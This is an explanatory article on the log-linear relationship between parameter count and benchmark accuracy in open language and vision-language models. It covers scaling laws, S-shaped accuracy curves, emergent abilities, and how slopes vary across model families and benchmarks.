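# Model size and benchmark accuracy in open language and vision-language models: what the log-linear relationship shows and what it does not

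## What does a plot of accuracy against model size show, and how is it read?

A language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer adjusts during training. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size, given in billions (B) or trillions (T). Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. They often relate size to ability with a scatter plot that has one point per model, with parameter count along the bottom on a logarithmic scale and benchmark accuracy up the side. On many benchmarks the points rise from left to right, roughly along a straight line. People use that line to choose between models, to guess sizes that developers keep secret and to forecast how later models will do.

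### Which models appear, and what counts as their size

Such a plot needs models of known size, which in practice means open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. (Many people call them open-source, though some developers release the weights without the training data.) Companies that keep their weights closed generally don't disclose the parameter count either, so *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) excluded closed models. Leaving them out can remove the most accurate models from the plot. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, tested twelve models but could place only nine on its size plot, and the three closed models it left off had ranked in the top three places.

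Using estimated sizes for closed models can change the result. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found a statistically significant correlation between parameter count and mean score across 17 models (r = 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect rising line). Three of those models were closed, and their sizes were estimates. Among the 14 open-weight models alone, no correlation with size was significant. Size may still have mattered, because with only 14 models a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to reach significance.

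In late 2026, open-weight models range from a few hundred million parameters to nearly three trillion. *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a page from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 2.4 trillion. The first open model in the three-trillion class, Kimi K3, came out in late July, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes a cybersecurity model from Cisco with 0.3 billion parameters. The largest of these models is about 9,000 times the size of the smallest, a range of almost four powers of ten.

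The parameter count in a model's name is approximate. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that its "3.7B" model has 5.06B parameters if the count includes the tables that turn pieces of text into numbers and back, but Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* lists it at 3.7B.

A much larger ambiguity comes from mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token (a word or a piece of one). A dense model uses all of them. As Raschka explains, the developer of an MoE model replaces each feed-forward block, the component that holds a large share of a model's parameters, with many parallel blocks called experts. A small router then picks a few experts for each token. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own description of its model, lists 896 experts, of which 16 work on any one token, so 104B of the 2.8T parameters are active at a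 time. The model's total and active sizes therefore differ by a factor of 27. Sugiura and colleagues plot the total. A reader who does not check which count a plot uses can misplace a point by more than one tenfold step on the size axis.

Vision-language models take images as well as text. In the models described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), a vision encoder turns an image into numerical features, a small connecting network compresses those features into tokens, and a language model processes the tokens alongside the text. The encoder grows much less than the language model, from about 300 million parameters in the 2B and 4B models to about 400 million in the larger ones, up to 235B. A tenfold increase in the size of a vision-language model is therefore mostly an increase in the size of its language model.

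A model family is the set of models that one developer releases in several sizes under one name and generation. Qwen3-VL, for example, has four dense models (2B, 4B, 8B and 32B) and two MoE models (30B-A3B and 235B-A22B), where the number after the "A" is the active parameters in billions. A plot can show one family or pool several, and the two kinds of plot support different conclusions.

### What the vertical axis counts

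Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing can still guess, so its expected score is the chance level, not zero. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scanned civil-service exam questions from five Eurasian regions, mixes questions with four options (chance level 25%) and five options (20%), so its overall chance level is 23.7%. The chance level is 42% in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), which tests whether models can tell where a person is looking. A score of 45% would therefore be about 21 percentage points above chance on the exam questions but only 3 points above chance on the gaze test.

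Models can also score below chance. One 7B model scored 7.21% on EuraGovExam, whose scoring script marks a reply wrong if it lacks a final answer in the required form. Some of the difference between models at the bottom of a plot may therefore come from whether they follow the answer format.

The way scores are averaged and how long the model may reason before it answers also move the points up or down. Sugiura and colleagues give each of their six exams equal weight, so a tax exam with 40 questions counts as much as an accounting exam with 93. They also give partial credit for essays and forms, so their measure is strictly a score rather than an accuracy. Saxena and colleagues switched extended reasoning off to isolate the effect of size, whereas Sugiura and colleagues plotted models at their maximum effort. The heights of points in the two plots are therefore not comparable, though neither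 setting is wrong.

### The logarithmic axis and the slope

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so 1B, 10B, 100B and 1T are evenly spaced. A straight line on such a plot has the equation

A = b0 + b1 log10(N)

where A is accuracy in percent, N is the parameter count in billions, and log10(N) is the power to which one must raise 10 to get N. The slope, b1, is the number of percentage points gained when size is multiplied by ten. The intercept, b0, is the height of the line at 1B, because log10(1) is zero.

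On a made-up benchmark with b0 = 40 and b1 = 10, the line predicts about 48.5% accuracy for a 7B model, since the logarithm of 7 is 0.845. The logarithm of 70 is 1.845, so the prediction for a 70B model is 58.5%, exactly 10 points higher. Doubling the model size adds 10 × 0.301, or about 3 points, at any starting size. Going from 7B to 14B therefore adds as many points as going from 1T to 2T, although the first step takes seven billion extra parameters and the second takes a trillion. Adding one billion parameters gains 0.6 points at 7B and 0.06 at 70B. No benchmark can follow such a line indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and why the line should look straight before that limit needs a separate explanation.

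Logarithms come in different bases, and the same line has a different coefficient in each:

| Logarithm | Coefficient for the same line | What the coefficient measures | To get points per tenfold, multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| base 10 | 10.0 | points per tenfold increase | 1 |
| base e (natural) | 4.34 | points per 2.718-fold increase | 2.303 |
| base 2 | 3.01 | points per doubling | 3.322 |

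Papers do not always give the base of the logarithm, and the slope cannot be interpreted without it. Kim and colleagues report a trend of 16.8 × log(S), where S is the size in billions of parameters, but do not state the base. The slope is 16.8 points per tenfold increase in size if the base is 10, or 38.7 if it is e, which is what "log" means in most programming languages. Refitting the trend to the fourteen open models in their results table, at their published sizes, gives about 17.6 points per tenfold increase, so the base is 10.

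*TALENT* (2025) is harder to interpret. Its system answers questions about images of tables by having a vision-language model describe the table and a separate language model reason over the description. The fitted formula has a coefficient of 0.84 for the log of the vision-language model's size and 2.66 for the log of the language model's size, again with no base given. With the vision-language model held at 3B, enlarging the language model from 3B to 32B raised accuracy by 9 points, from 74.73% to 83.73%. Base 10 is very unlikely, because the formula would then predict a gain of under 3 points. Base 2 gives a gain of 9.1 points, close to the observed one, but it overestimates all three accuracies measured with the 3B vision-language model, and base e comes closer to them on the whole. The slope for the language model is therefore either about 6 or about 9 points per tenfold increase in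 size. The paper's main conclusion, that the language model's size matters roughly three times as much, holds either way, because the ratio of the two coefficients does not depend on the base.

### Scatter around the line

Real points do not sit on the line. A point's residual is its actual accuracy minus the accuracy the line gives for that model size. The standard fitting method picks the b0 and b1 that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. In the refit of the EuraGovExam table, the line passes through 21.8% at 7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.3%, a residual of about +10 points, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 12.4%, a residual of about −9 points.

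R² is the share of the variation in accuracy among the plotted models that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line does no better than giving every model the average score. For a fit with one variable, R² is the square of the correlation r, so the r of 0.82 that Sugiura and colleagues report corresponds to an R² of 0.67. Kim and colleagues found an R² of 0.41. On the gaze test, across 106 vision-language models, R² was below 0.01, so the line accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

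An R² in the middle of that range is easy to overinterpret. On EuraGovExam, model size leaves 0.59 of the variance in scores unexplained. The typical residual shrinks with the square root of the unexplained share, and the square root of 0.59 is 0.77, so knowing a model's size reduces the typical error in guessing its score by only about a quarter.

R² also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose accuracy rises 10 points per tenfold increase in size and models typically miss the line by 5 points. If the models are spread evenly over a tenfold range of sizes on the log scale, R² is about 0.25. If they are spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range, with the same slope and misses, R² is about 0.84. The range of sizes therefore matters when comparing results from Kim and colleagues, whose open models run from 2B to 72B parameters, with those from Li (2026). *Incompressible Knowledge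 Probes* reports an R² of 0.91 on a test of obscure facts, using 93 models from 135M to 1.6T parameters.

A prediction interval is more useful for a statement about one model, since it gives the range that should contain a new model's result with a stated probability. On the EuraGovExam refit, the 90% interval for a new 7B model runs from about 4% to 39%. Even Li's much tighter line, which he uses to estimate size from score, has a 90% interval from about a third to three times the estimate. Many plots instead shade a confidence band, which shows how uncertain the line's position is. That band narrows as researchers add models, even though individual models remain just as scattered around the line.

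### Three claims that one plot can suggest

The weakest claim is that larger models score higher on average. A slope clearly above zero is enough to support this for the plotted models and benchmark. Kim and colleagues found such a slope despite the wide scatter.

Saying that size predicts a given model's score is a stronger claim, and it depends more on the residuals than on the slope. On JFinBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Kimi K3 by 3.5 points although both have 2.8T parameters, so no line or curve fitted to total size could account for the difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 beat three models of about a trillion parameters by 11 points or more, though it is roughly half their size. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a study of small models working as software agents, mentions a 4.7B model that outscored a 35.5B one on the same eighteen tasks. The larger model was an MoE with only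 about 3B active parameters, so a plot against active size would have shown the two in the expected order.

A plot of released models cannot establish that making a model larger would raise its score, even if the points lie close to the line, because developers rarely change size alone. When Z.ai went from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5, it increased the parameter count from 355B to 744B, and scores jumped. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) credits most of the jump to size and some to a better training pipeline. That is a reasonable guess, but the scores cannot be used to separate the two effects because both changed together. Comparing models within one family helps only partly. Saxena and colleagues point out that members of a family may still differ in training data, vision encoder and other respects. In the K2-Horizon family, the 0.9B model was trained on 5 trillion tokens of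 text and the 7B model on 22 trillion, so a line through both mixes the effect of size with the effect of data.

The causal claim needs an experiment that varies size and holds everything else fixed. Four of the K2 Team's six models come close, since they range from 3.7B to 36B parameters but share the same 22 trillion training tokens and training recipe. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) goes further and varies size and data separately. It trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13B parameters, on each of eight amounts of text, then tested them on questions about images. Accuracy generally rose with size, which is direct evidence that size itself helps, but these models were trained on at most 100 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the K2 models' total.

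## Why would accuracy rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size?

Two effects can make accuracy rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size, though no law requires it. First, the regularities that researchers have measured most carefully concern training loss rather than accuracy, and they lead to an S-shaped accuracy curve whose middle part is nearly straight. Second, models begin to answer easy and hard questions correctly at different sizes, so averaging over a benchmark's questions stretches the curve into something closer to a line. Both effects probably contribute to most real plots.

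### From size to loss

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

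Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with size. They trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because this gave a much cleaner trend. As long as the model had enough training data, the loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

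with N in single parameters, not billions. This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84.

Taken literally, the formula lets the loss of a large enough model approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must flatten before then. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula and added a term for the number of training tokens, D:

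L(N, D) = E + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

The fit gave E = 1.69, a = 406.4 and b = 410.7. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text.

Each tenfold increase in size cuts the size penalty to 46% of its previous value. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, for example, the formula gives a loss of 2.207 at 1B parameters, 2.015 at 10B, 1.927 at 100B and 1.887 at 1T. The loss falls by 0.192, then 0.088, then 0.040, so it does not follow a straight line against the logarithm of size. Accuracy can rise in a straight line only if the same reduction in loss adds more accuracy as the loss gets lower.

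These formulas summarise experiments, and nobody has derived them from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such power laws as local models, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Hoffmann formula's predictions got worse the further the target model's training compute exceeded that of the models used to fit the formula.

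### From loss to accuracy

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether model size still helps predict benchmark scores once the loss is known. They trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and ran each copy on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted score against loss, the points from all three sizes fell on the same curve. Another 28 models, with 300M to 6B parameters and between 33 and 500 billion training tokens, showed the same pattern.

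On this evidence, a larger model scores higher because it reaches a lower loss on the same text, and a smaller model can catch up by training for longer. The result holds when the text collection, the way it is split into tokens and the architecture are all fixed, so it does not justify comparing losses reported by different developers.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their formula, shows the same thing at a larger scale. It has 70B parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The older Gopher has 280B parameters but was trained on about a quarter as much text, so the two took the same amount of compute. The formula gives a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.98). On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

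Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned the two steps into formulas. Their first step is a power law in size and data like the one above, except that they measure the loss on worked answers to the benchmark questions instead of on general text. Their second step is a sigmoid, or S-curve, which one can write as

accuracy = d + c / (1 + exp(k(L − m)))

with k positive. When the loss L is very high, accuracy is close to d, the level of random guessing. When the loss is very low, accuracy approaches d + c, the upper limit. The halfway point is at L = m, and k sets how steep the curve is there. Xiao and colleagues fitted this curve to models under 4B parameters, and it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters well. Two models are a small test, though they lay far outside the fitted range.

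Each tenfold increase in size reduces loss by less than the one before, but accuracy follows a sigmoid as loss falls. Below the sigmoid's halfway point, each further drop in loss raises accuracy by more than an equal drop before it. This partly offsets the shrinking reductions in loss, so accuracy can rise by similar amounts for each tenfold increase in size. Above the halfway point, equal drops in loss also bring smaller and smaller gains in accuracy, so the gains from size shrink. If the training data stay fixed, accuracy can level off well below 100%. Under the Hoffmann formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, and accuracy would level off at the score corresponding to that loss.

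### Why the middle looks straight

Suppose that accuracy on a four-option benchmark depends on size as

A = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−2(log10 N − 10)))

where log10 N is 9 for a 1B model and 10 for a 10B model. The chance level is 25%, and a 10B model is halfway between chance and a perfect score. The formula gives 33.9% at 1B, 62.5% at 10B and 91.1% at 100B. These three points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 28.6 points per tenfold increase. Anyone who extended the line to 1T would predict about 120%, whereas the curve gives 98.7%.

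The fit is exact partly because the example uses a symmetric curve and three sizes evenly spaced around its midpoint. But even between those sizes, the curve stays within about 3 points of the line from 1B to 100B. Scatter as wide as that on EuraGovExam would hide a bend that small.

### Mixing easy and hard questions

The explanation so far has used one S-curve for the whole benchmark. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, point out that benchmark accuracy combines results on many questions, so the trend depends on which questions the benchmark contains. If each question has its own S-curve, an easy one might have its midpoint at 100M parameters and a hard one at 1T.

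Suppose every question's curve has the same shape as the one in the last example, but the midpoints are spread evenly (on the log scale) from 100M to 1T. The table compares the average of those curves with the single curve. Each straight line in the table passes through its curve's values at 1B, 10B and 100B.

| Size | Single S-curve | Line through its middle | Average of spread-out curves | Line through its middle |
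|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 26.3% | 5.4% | 31.5% | 27.3% |
| 1B | 33.9% | 33.9% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 10B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 100B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| 1T | 98.7% | 119.6% | 93.5% | 97.7% |

Between 1B and 100B parameters, the average stays within about 0.2 points of its straight line, compared with 3 points for the single curve. At 100M and 1T, the average is about 4 points off its line, compared with 21 for the single curve. Accuracy on a mixed benchmark can therefore stay close to a straight line over four powers of ten, roughly the whole range of current open-weight models.

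The slope has also dropped, from 28.6 to 17.6 points per tenfold increase in size, although every question is as sensitive to size as before. In the middle of the range, the slope is roughly the gap between chance and 100% divided by the number of powers of ten the midpoints span, here 75 / 4, or about 19. If the same kind of questions spanned eight powers of ten, the slope would be about half that. A shallow slope alone therefore doesn't show that size matters less for the skill, because the benchmark may cover a wide range of difficulty.

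*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) provides good evidence that averaging smooths out irregular curves, although its horizontal axis is working time, not model size. It tracked the scores of AI agents as they spent up to 12 hours, and sometimes longer, on each of 134 tasks. Curves for single tasks had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. The average over all the tasks was smooth, and the error of the fitted S-curve fell steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks. In the paper's theory, the average is a single S-curve when the tasks' midpoints lie close together, but widely spread midpoints can break that form. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where spreading out the midpoints turned the S-curve into a curve much closer to a line.

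### Why factual questions may be a special case

For questions about facts, a few assumptions about text and learning can produce a straight line. Writers mention a few facts constantly and most facts rarely. Suppose that the frequency of facts follows a simple power law, in which a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 1,000th most common fact appears a thousandth as often as the most common one. Suppose also that a model learns facts in order from most to least frequent, and that the number it can store is proportional to its size.

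If the people who write the test choose facts in proportion to how often text mentions them, a model that knows the R most common facts out of M can answer this share of the questions:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/R) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ ln R / ln M

Accuracy then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of R, and so with the logarithm of size. With a billion facts in total, each tenfold increase in size adds about 11 percentage points, until the model has stored them all.

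The result depends heavily on how people choose the questions. If they drew facts at random from the full list, accuracy would be proportional to R and would curve steeply upwards on a logarithmic axis. The result depends less on the assumption that storage grows in proportion to size, because storage that grew as any power of N would also give a straight line, with a different slope. Li's test of obscure facts builds on the frequency argument.

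Older results fit the argument but don't confirm it. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, studied 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many research groups. A set of questions about facts from Wikidata was among the five tasks whose scores they could predict best. BIG-bench's creators had already marked this task as scaling in a nearly straight line, but they had marked a language-mapping task the same way, so a straight line does not identify the mechanism behind it.

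### How well the S-curve fits

Owen (2024) compared ways of relating scale to benchmark scores and found that a logistic (sigmoid) curve was the most accurate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports this result and adds that linear functions predicted scores poorly. In Owen's formula as Kearns gives it, scale means training compute, which combines model size with the amount of data. The result is therefore more direct evidence for the shape of the curve than for using parameter count as the measure of scale.

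Kearns fitted a logistic curve with a floor at chance level to predict accuracy from parameter count alone, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench. The R² ranged from 0.12 on a logic puzzle about who is lying to 0.52 on a task about humorous changes to names. A better curve shape therefore does little to explain the scatter between models of similar size.

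Krajewski and colleagues had much tighter control, since they trained their own models, with up to 17B parameters, and kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. They skipped the loss step and fitted accuracy directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = a / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, so 62.5% on a four-option test becomes Q = 0.5. They rejected a plain power law for accuracy because it could only bend downwards, whereas on some benchmarks the measured curve bent upwards at low compute and downwards at high compute. Their formula has both bends. Its predictions for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit it were off by an average of 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They argue that predicting loss first and then accuracy compounds the errors of the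 two steps. That is a good reason to forecast in one step, but loss may still play a part in the mechanism.

Their curve is steepest 37% of the way from chance to a perfect score, whereas a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. Existing data may not be enough to show which is right. In *EdgeBench*, four kinds of S-curve fit almost equally well, with typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points, while a straight line in the logarithm of time fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.717.

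The same shape appears in models that take images. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave 19 open vision-language models, from 256M to 38B parameters, six tasks that psychologists use with children aged 5 to 12. They also included three commercial models with estimated sizes. Accuracy rose approximately logistically with the logarithm of parameter count, and the trend was broadly the same within model families.

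### Floors and ceilings

Two tasks in LEVANTE-bench show what happens at the ends of the curve. In mental rotation, the model has to decide which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third, and every model scored about 50%, which is chance. In maths, two of the commercial models answered every retained question correctly. Accuracy is flat at these ends because the questions are too hard or too easy to separate the models, so these results don't show whether a larger model would do better on questions of a different difficulty.

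Less extreme cases are easier to miss. In the single-curve example, going from 10B to 100B adds 28.6 points, while going from 100B to 1T adds only 7.6 under the same formula. A developer who saw only the second step might conclude that increasing model size no longer helped. The practical ceiling can also be below 100% because, as Krajewski and colleagues point out, some popular benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

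Models that score near chance also distort a fitted line. Adding a 10M and a 100M model to the three in the example cuts the slope from 28.6 to 16.8 points per tenfold increase in size, because the two extra models score close to 25%. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when they fitted their formula, because scores that low were noisy. Xiao and colleagues trained small models, with up to 0.8B parameters, for the first step. Most of these scored at about chance on the benchmark questions, so they needed other, better-trained models to fit the second step.

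### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

On some tasks, scores have stayed near the floor over a wide range of sizes and then risen steeply. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. According to Kearns, one of their examples was modular arithmetic, where accuracy suddenly began to rise once training compute passed about 10^22 operations. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that many readers took such results as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do.

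Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule produced most of the jumps. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that only a perfect match counts and that errors on different tokens are independent. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 70% per token the score is 2.8%, at 80% it is 10.7% and at 90% it is 34.9%. Accuracy per token rises by ten points at each step, but the score barely rises at first and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a 0.6% success rate will usually score zero on a hundred questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the probability of the right answer or the number of edits needed to correct the model's answer, most of the jumps disappeared.

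Later work supports much of this argument. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict BIG-bench scores from the model family, its size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. It did almost as well on the supposedly emergent tasks (R² of 0.94) as on the rest (0.95). This was a fairly easy test, because the network had usually seen results for similar models on the same task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also cites DataDecide, a 2025 experiment with 25 collections of training text. Continuous scores from small models made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. The experiment tried to predict which training text would work best at a larger scale, which is easier than predicting accuracy itself.

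But the scoring rule does not explain everything. Du and colleagues found that on MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two sets of maths problems, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained when they scored the two exam benchmarks by the probability of the correct option, which is a continuous measure. The Brier score, another continuous measure, did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's criticism and still reports abrupt changes in continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. Those changes happened during the training of small models, so they show that learning can be sudden, but not that performance jumps as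 models get larger.

All-or-nothing scoring probably made many of the original jumps look sharper than they were, but some tasks probably do stay out of reach until the loss is low enough. If they do, the size at which a jump appears depends on the amount of training data as well as the task, because more data also lowers the loss. In the Hoffmann formula, a loss of 2.2 takes about 9B parameters with 100 billion training tokens, but only about 1B with 1.4 trillion. Du's losses come from different text, so these sizes do not apply to the models in that experiment, but the direction of the effect is the same. An ability that first appears at 9B in one generation may appear at 1B in a later generation that trains on more text.

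## Within one model family, do larger models score higher?

Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones in the same family. Saxena and colleagues tested four families of open vision-language models on nine sets of questions, and overall accuracy rose in 94 of the 99 steps from one dense model to the next larger one in its family. The amount of improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. It also does not measure the effect of model size alone, because developers change other things between the sizes they release.

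### From rankings to slopes

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 language models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks, using the same prompts for every model. It ranked them by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against the others. Within a family, such as OpenAI's or Cohere's, larger models always had higher win rates for accuracy, but size predicted accuracy poorly across families. Win rates don't measure margins, so beating a smaller model by 0.1 points on every task counts the same as beating it by 20.

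Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, estimated how much scores rise with model size within a family. They gave each model 4,407 everyday statements, such as "A grain of sand is very small", and asked whether it agreed and whether most people would agree. The score combines how often the model's own answer matched the majority of human raters and how often it correctly predicted that majority. They fitted a mixed-effects regression to 23 models in six families, estimating one average slope while allowing some families to score higher than others at every size. The slope was 8.6 points per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 13.4. The average slope is therefore very likely positive, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about four.

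Individual families were far from that average. The smallest Flan-T5 model, with 80 million parameters, scored 34.2% and the 11B model scored 80.4%, a gain of about 22 points per tenfold increase in size. In the LLaMA-2 family, the smallest model did best. The 7B version scored higher than 33% of the human participants, the 13B version higher than almost none, and the 70B version higher than 7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the three on different data, but they have no direct evidence. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a 2026 study of 41 open models, tested whether a model can work out that someone holds a mistaken belief. OLMo 2 13B was the most accurate, ahead of the larger OLMo 2 32B.

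The slopes were steeper for factual recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the references against bibliographic databases and scored them for accuracy and relevance. On a 0-to-100 scale, scores rose by about 22 points for each tenfold increase in model size in the Mistral and Llama families, 24 in Gemma and 37 in Qwen3. Within each family, size accounted for 74% to 94% of the variation in scores.

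Qwen3's slope is steep partly because of a floor effect. The smallest Qwen3 model in the study, the 8B, scored only 5 out of 100. It mostly invented references. The first authors of 236 of them shared 62 surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. When a family's smallest model scores near zero and its largest scores much higher, the slope will be steep even if the family gains no more than others once its models can do the task.

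The papers that larger models recalled correctly were also more obscure. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. This fits the frequency argument for factual questions.

### The same models on different benchmarks

The table shows scores for the four dense Qwen3-VL models on four of the benchmarks in Saxena and colleagues' full results, so readers can compare slopes across benchmarks for the same models. MathVista has maths problems with figures, MMMU has university-level questions, BLINK tests visual perception, often across several images, and MMBench covers a broad range of visual skills.

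| Benchmark | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B | R² of a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 57.2% | 70.9% | 73.6% | 79.4% | 0.82 |
| MMMU (test set) | 41.6% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 57.0% | 0.94 |
| BLINK | 54.7% | 66.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 0.50 |
| MMBench | 84.1% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 0.84 |

Almost all of the gain on BLINK comes between 2B and 4B. The eightfold increase from 4B to 32B adds 0.3 points. It is unclear whether the 32B model is better than the 8B, because the 8B scored higher in Qwen's own tests, at 69.1% against 67.3%. BLINK has 1,901 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of questions alone.

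Fitting the same kind of line to the dense models of two other families gives these slopes, in points per tenfold increase in size:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL (2B to 32B) | InternVL3.5 (1B to 38B) | Gemma 3 (4B to 27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 16.6 | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| MMMU (test set) | 12.0 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| BLINK | 8.0 | 8.7 | 16.9 |
| MMBench | 5.8 | 7.6 | 8.1 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the families differ by only a few points. Within Qwen3-VL, by contrast, the slope on MathVista is almost three times the slope on MMBench. It therefore makes little sense to state a family's gain per tenfold increase in model size without naming the benchmark. The slope on MMBench is smaller partly because Qwen3-VL-2B already scores 84% there, so larger models can gain at most 16 points.

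The size of the gap between larger and smaller models also depends on the question format. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical questions. The larger model led by an average of 7.2 points on multiple choice, and by 10.9 points on mostly the same questions without the answer options. Guessing probably explains most of the difference between the two leads, because lucky guesses on a four-option test shrink any gap in knowledge by a quarter, which would reduce 10.9 points to about 8.

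How much accuracy rises with size depends on the model family. Gemma 3's slope on BLINK is about twice that of the other two families. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) found that accuracy rose with size in all four families it compared. However, going from 7B to 13B barely helped LLaVA, while going from 4B to 8B helped Qwen3-VL considerably more, even though both steps roughly double the parameter count.

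In the results from Saxena and colleagues, accuracy fell on five steps up in model size, and three of those drops were half a point or less. The largest drop was in Molmo 2, whose 8B model scored 4.2 points below the 4B model on BLINK. These are overall scores, and a larger model can score higher overall while doing worse on particular kinds of question.

### Smaller gains among the largest models

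In several families, accuracy rises less at the larger sizes than a straight line implies. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a paper on models that choose between given options, tested five dense Qwen3.5 models on 9,212 questions. The 0.8B model got 48.9% right, the 2B 57.6%, the 4B 76.8%, the 9B 82.2% and the 27B 86.5%. Per tenfold increase in model size, the four gains are about 22, 64, 15 and 9 points, which is roughly an S-curve that flattens towards a ceiling.

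In *VLM@school*, Peinl and Tischler (2025) tested 13 open models on 2,038 open-ended questions in German about images from nine middle-school subjects. They found that accuracy rose sharply from models under 10B to those between 14B and 38B, but only slightly from there to models above 70B. InternVL3, for example, scored 27.9% at 8B, 32.8% at 14B, 36.9% at 38B and 38.2% at 78B. None of the 13 models reached 45%, so a ceiling on scores cannot explain the small gain at the largest sizes.

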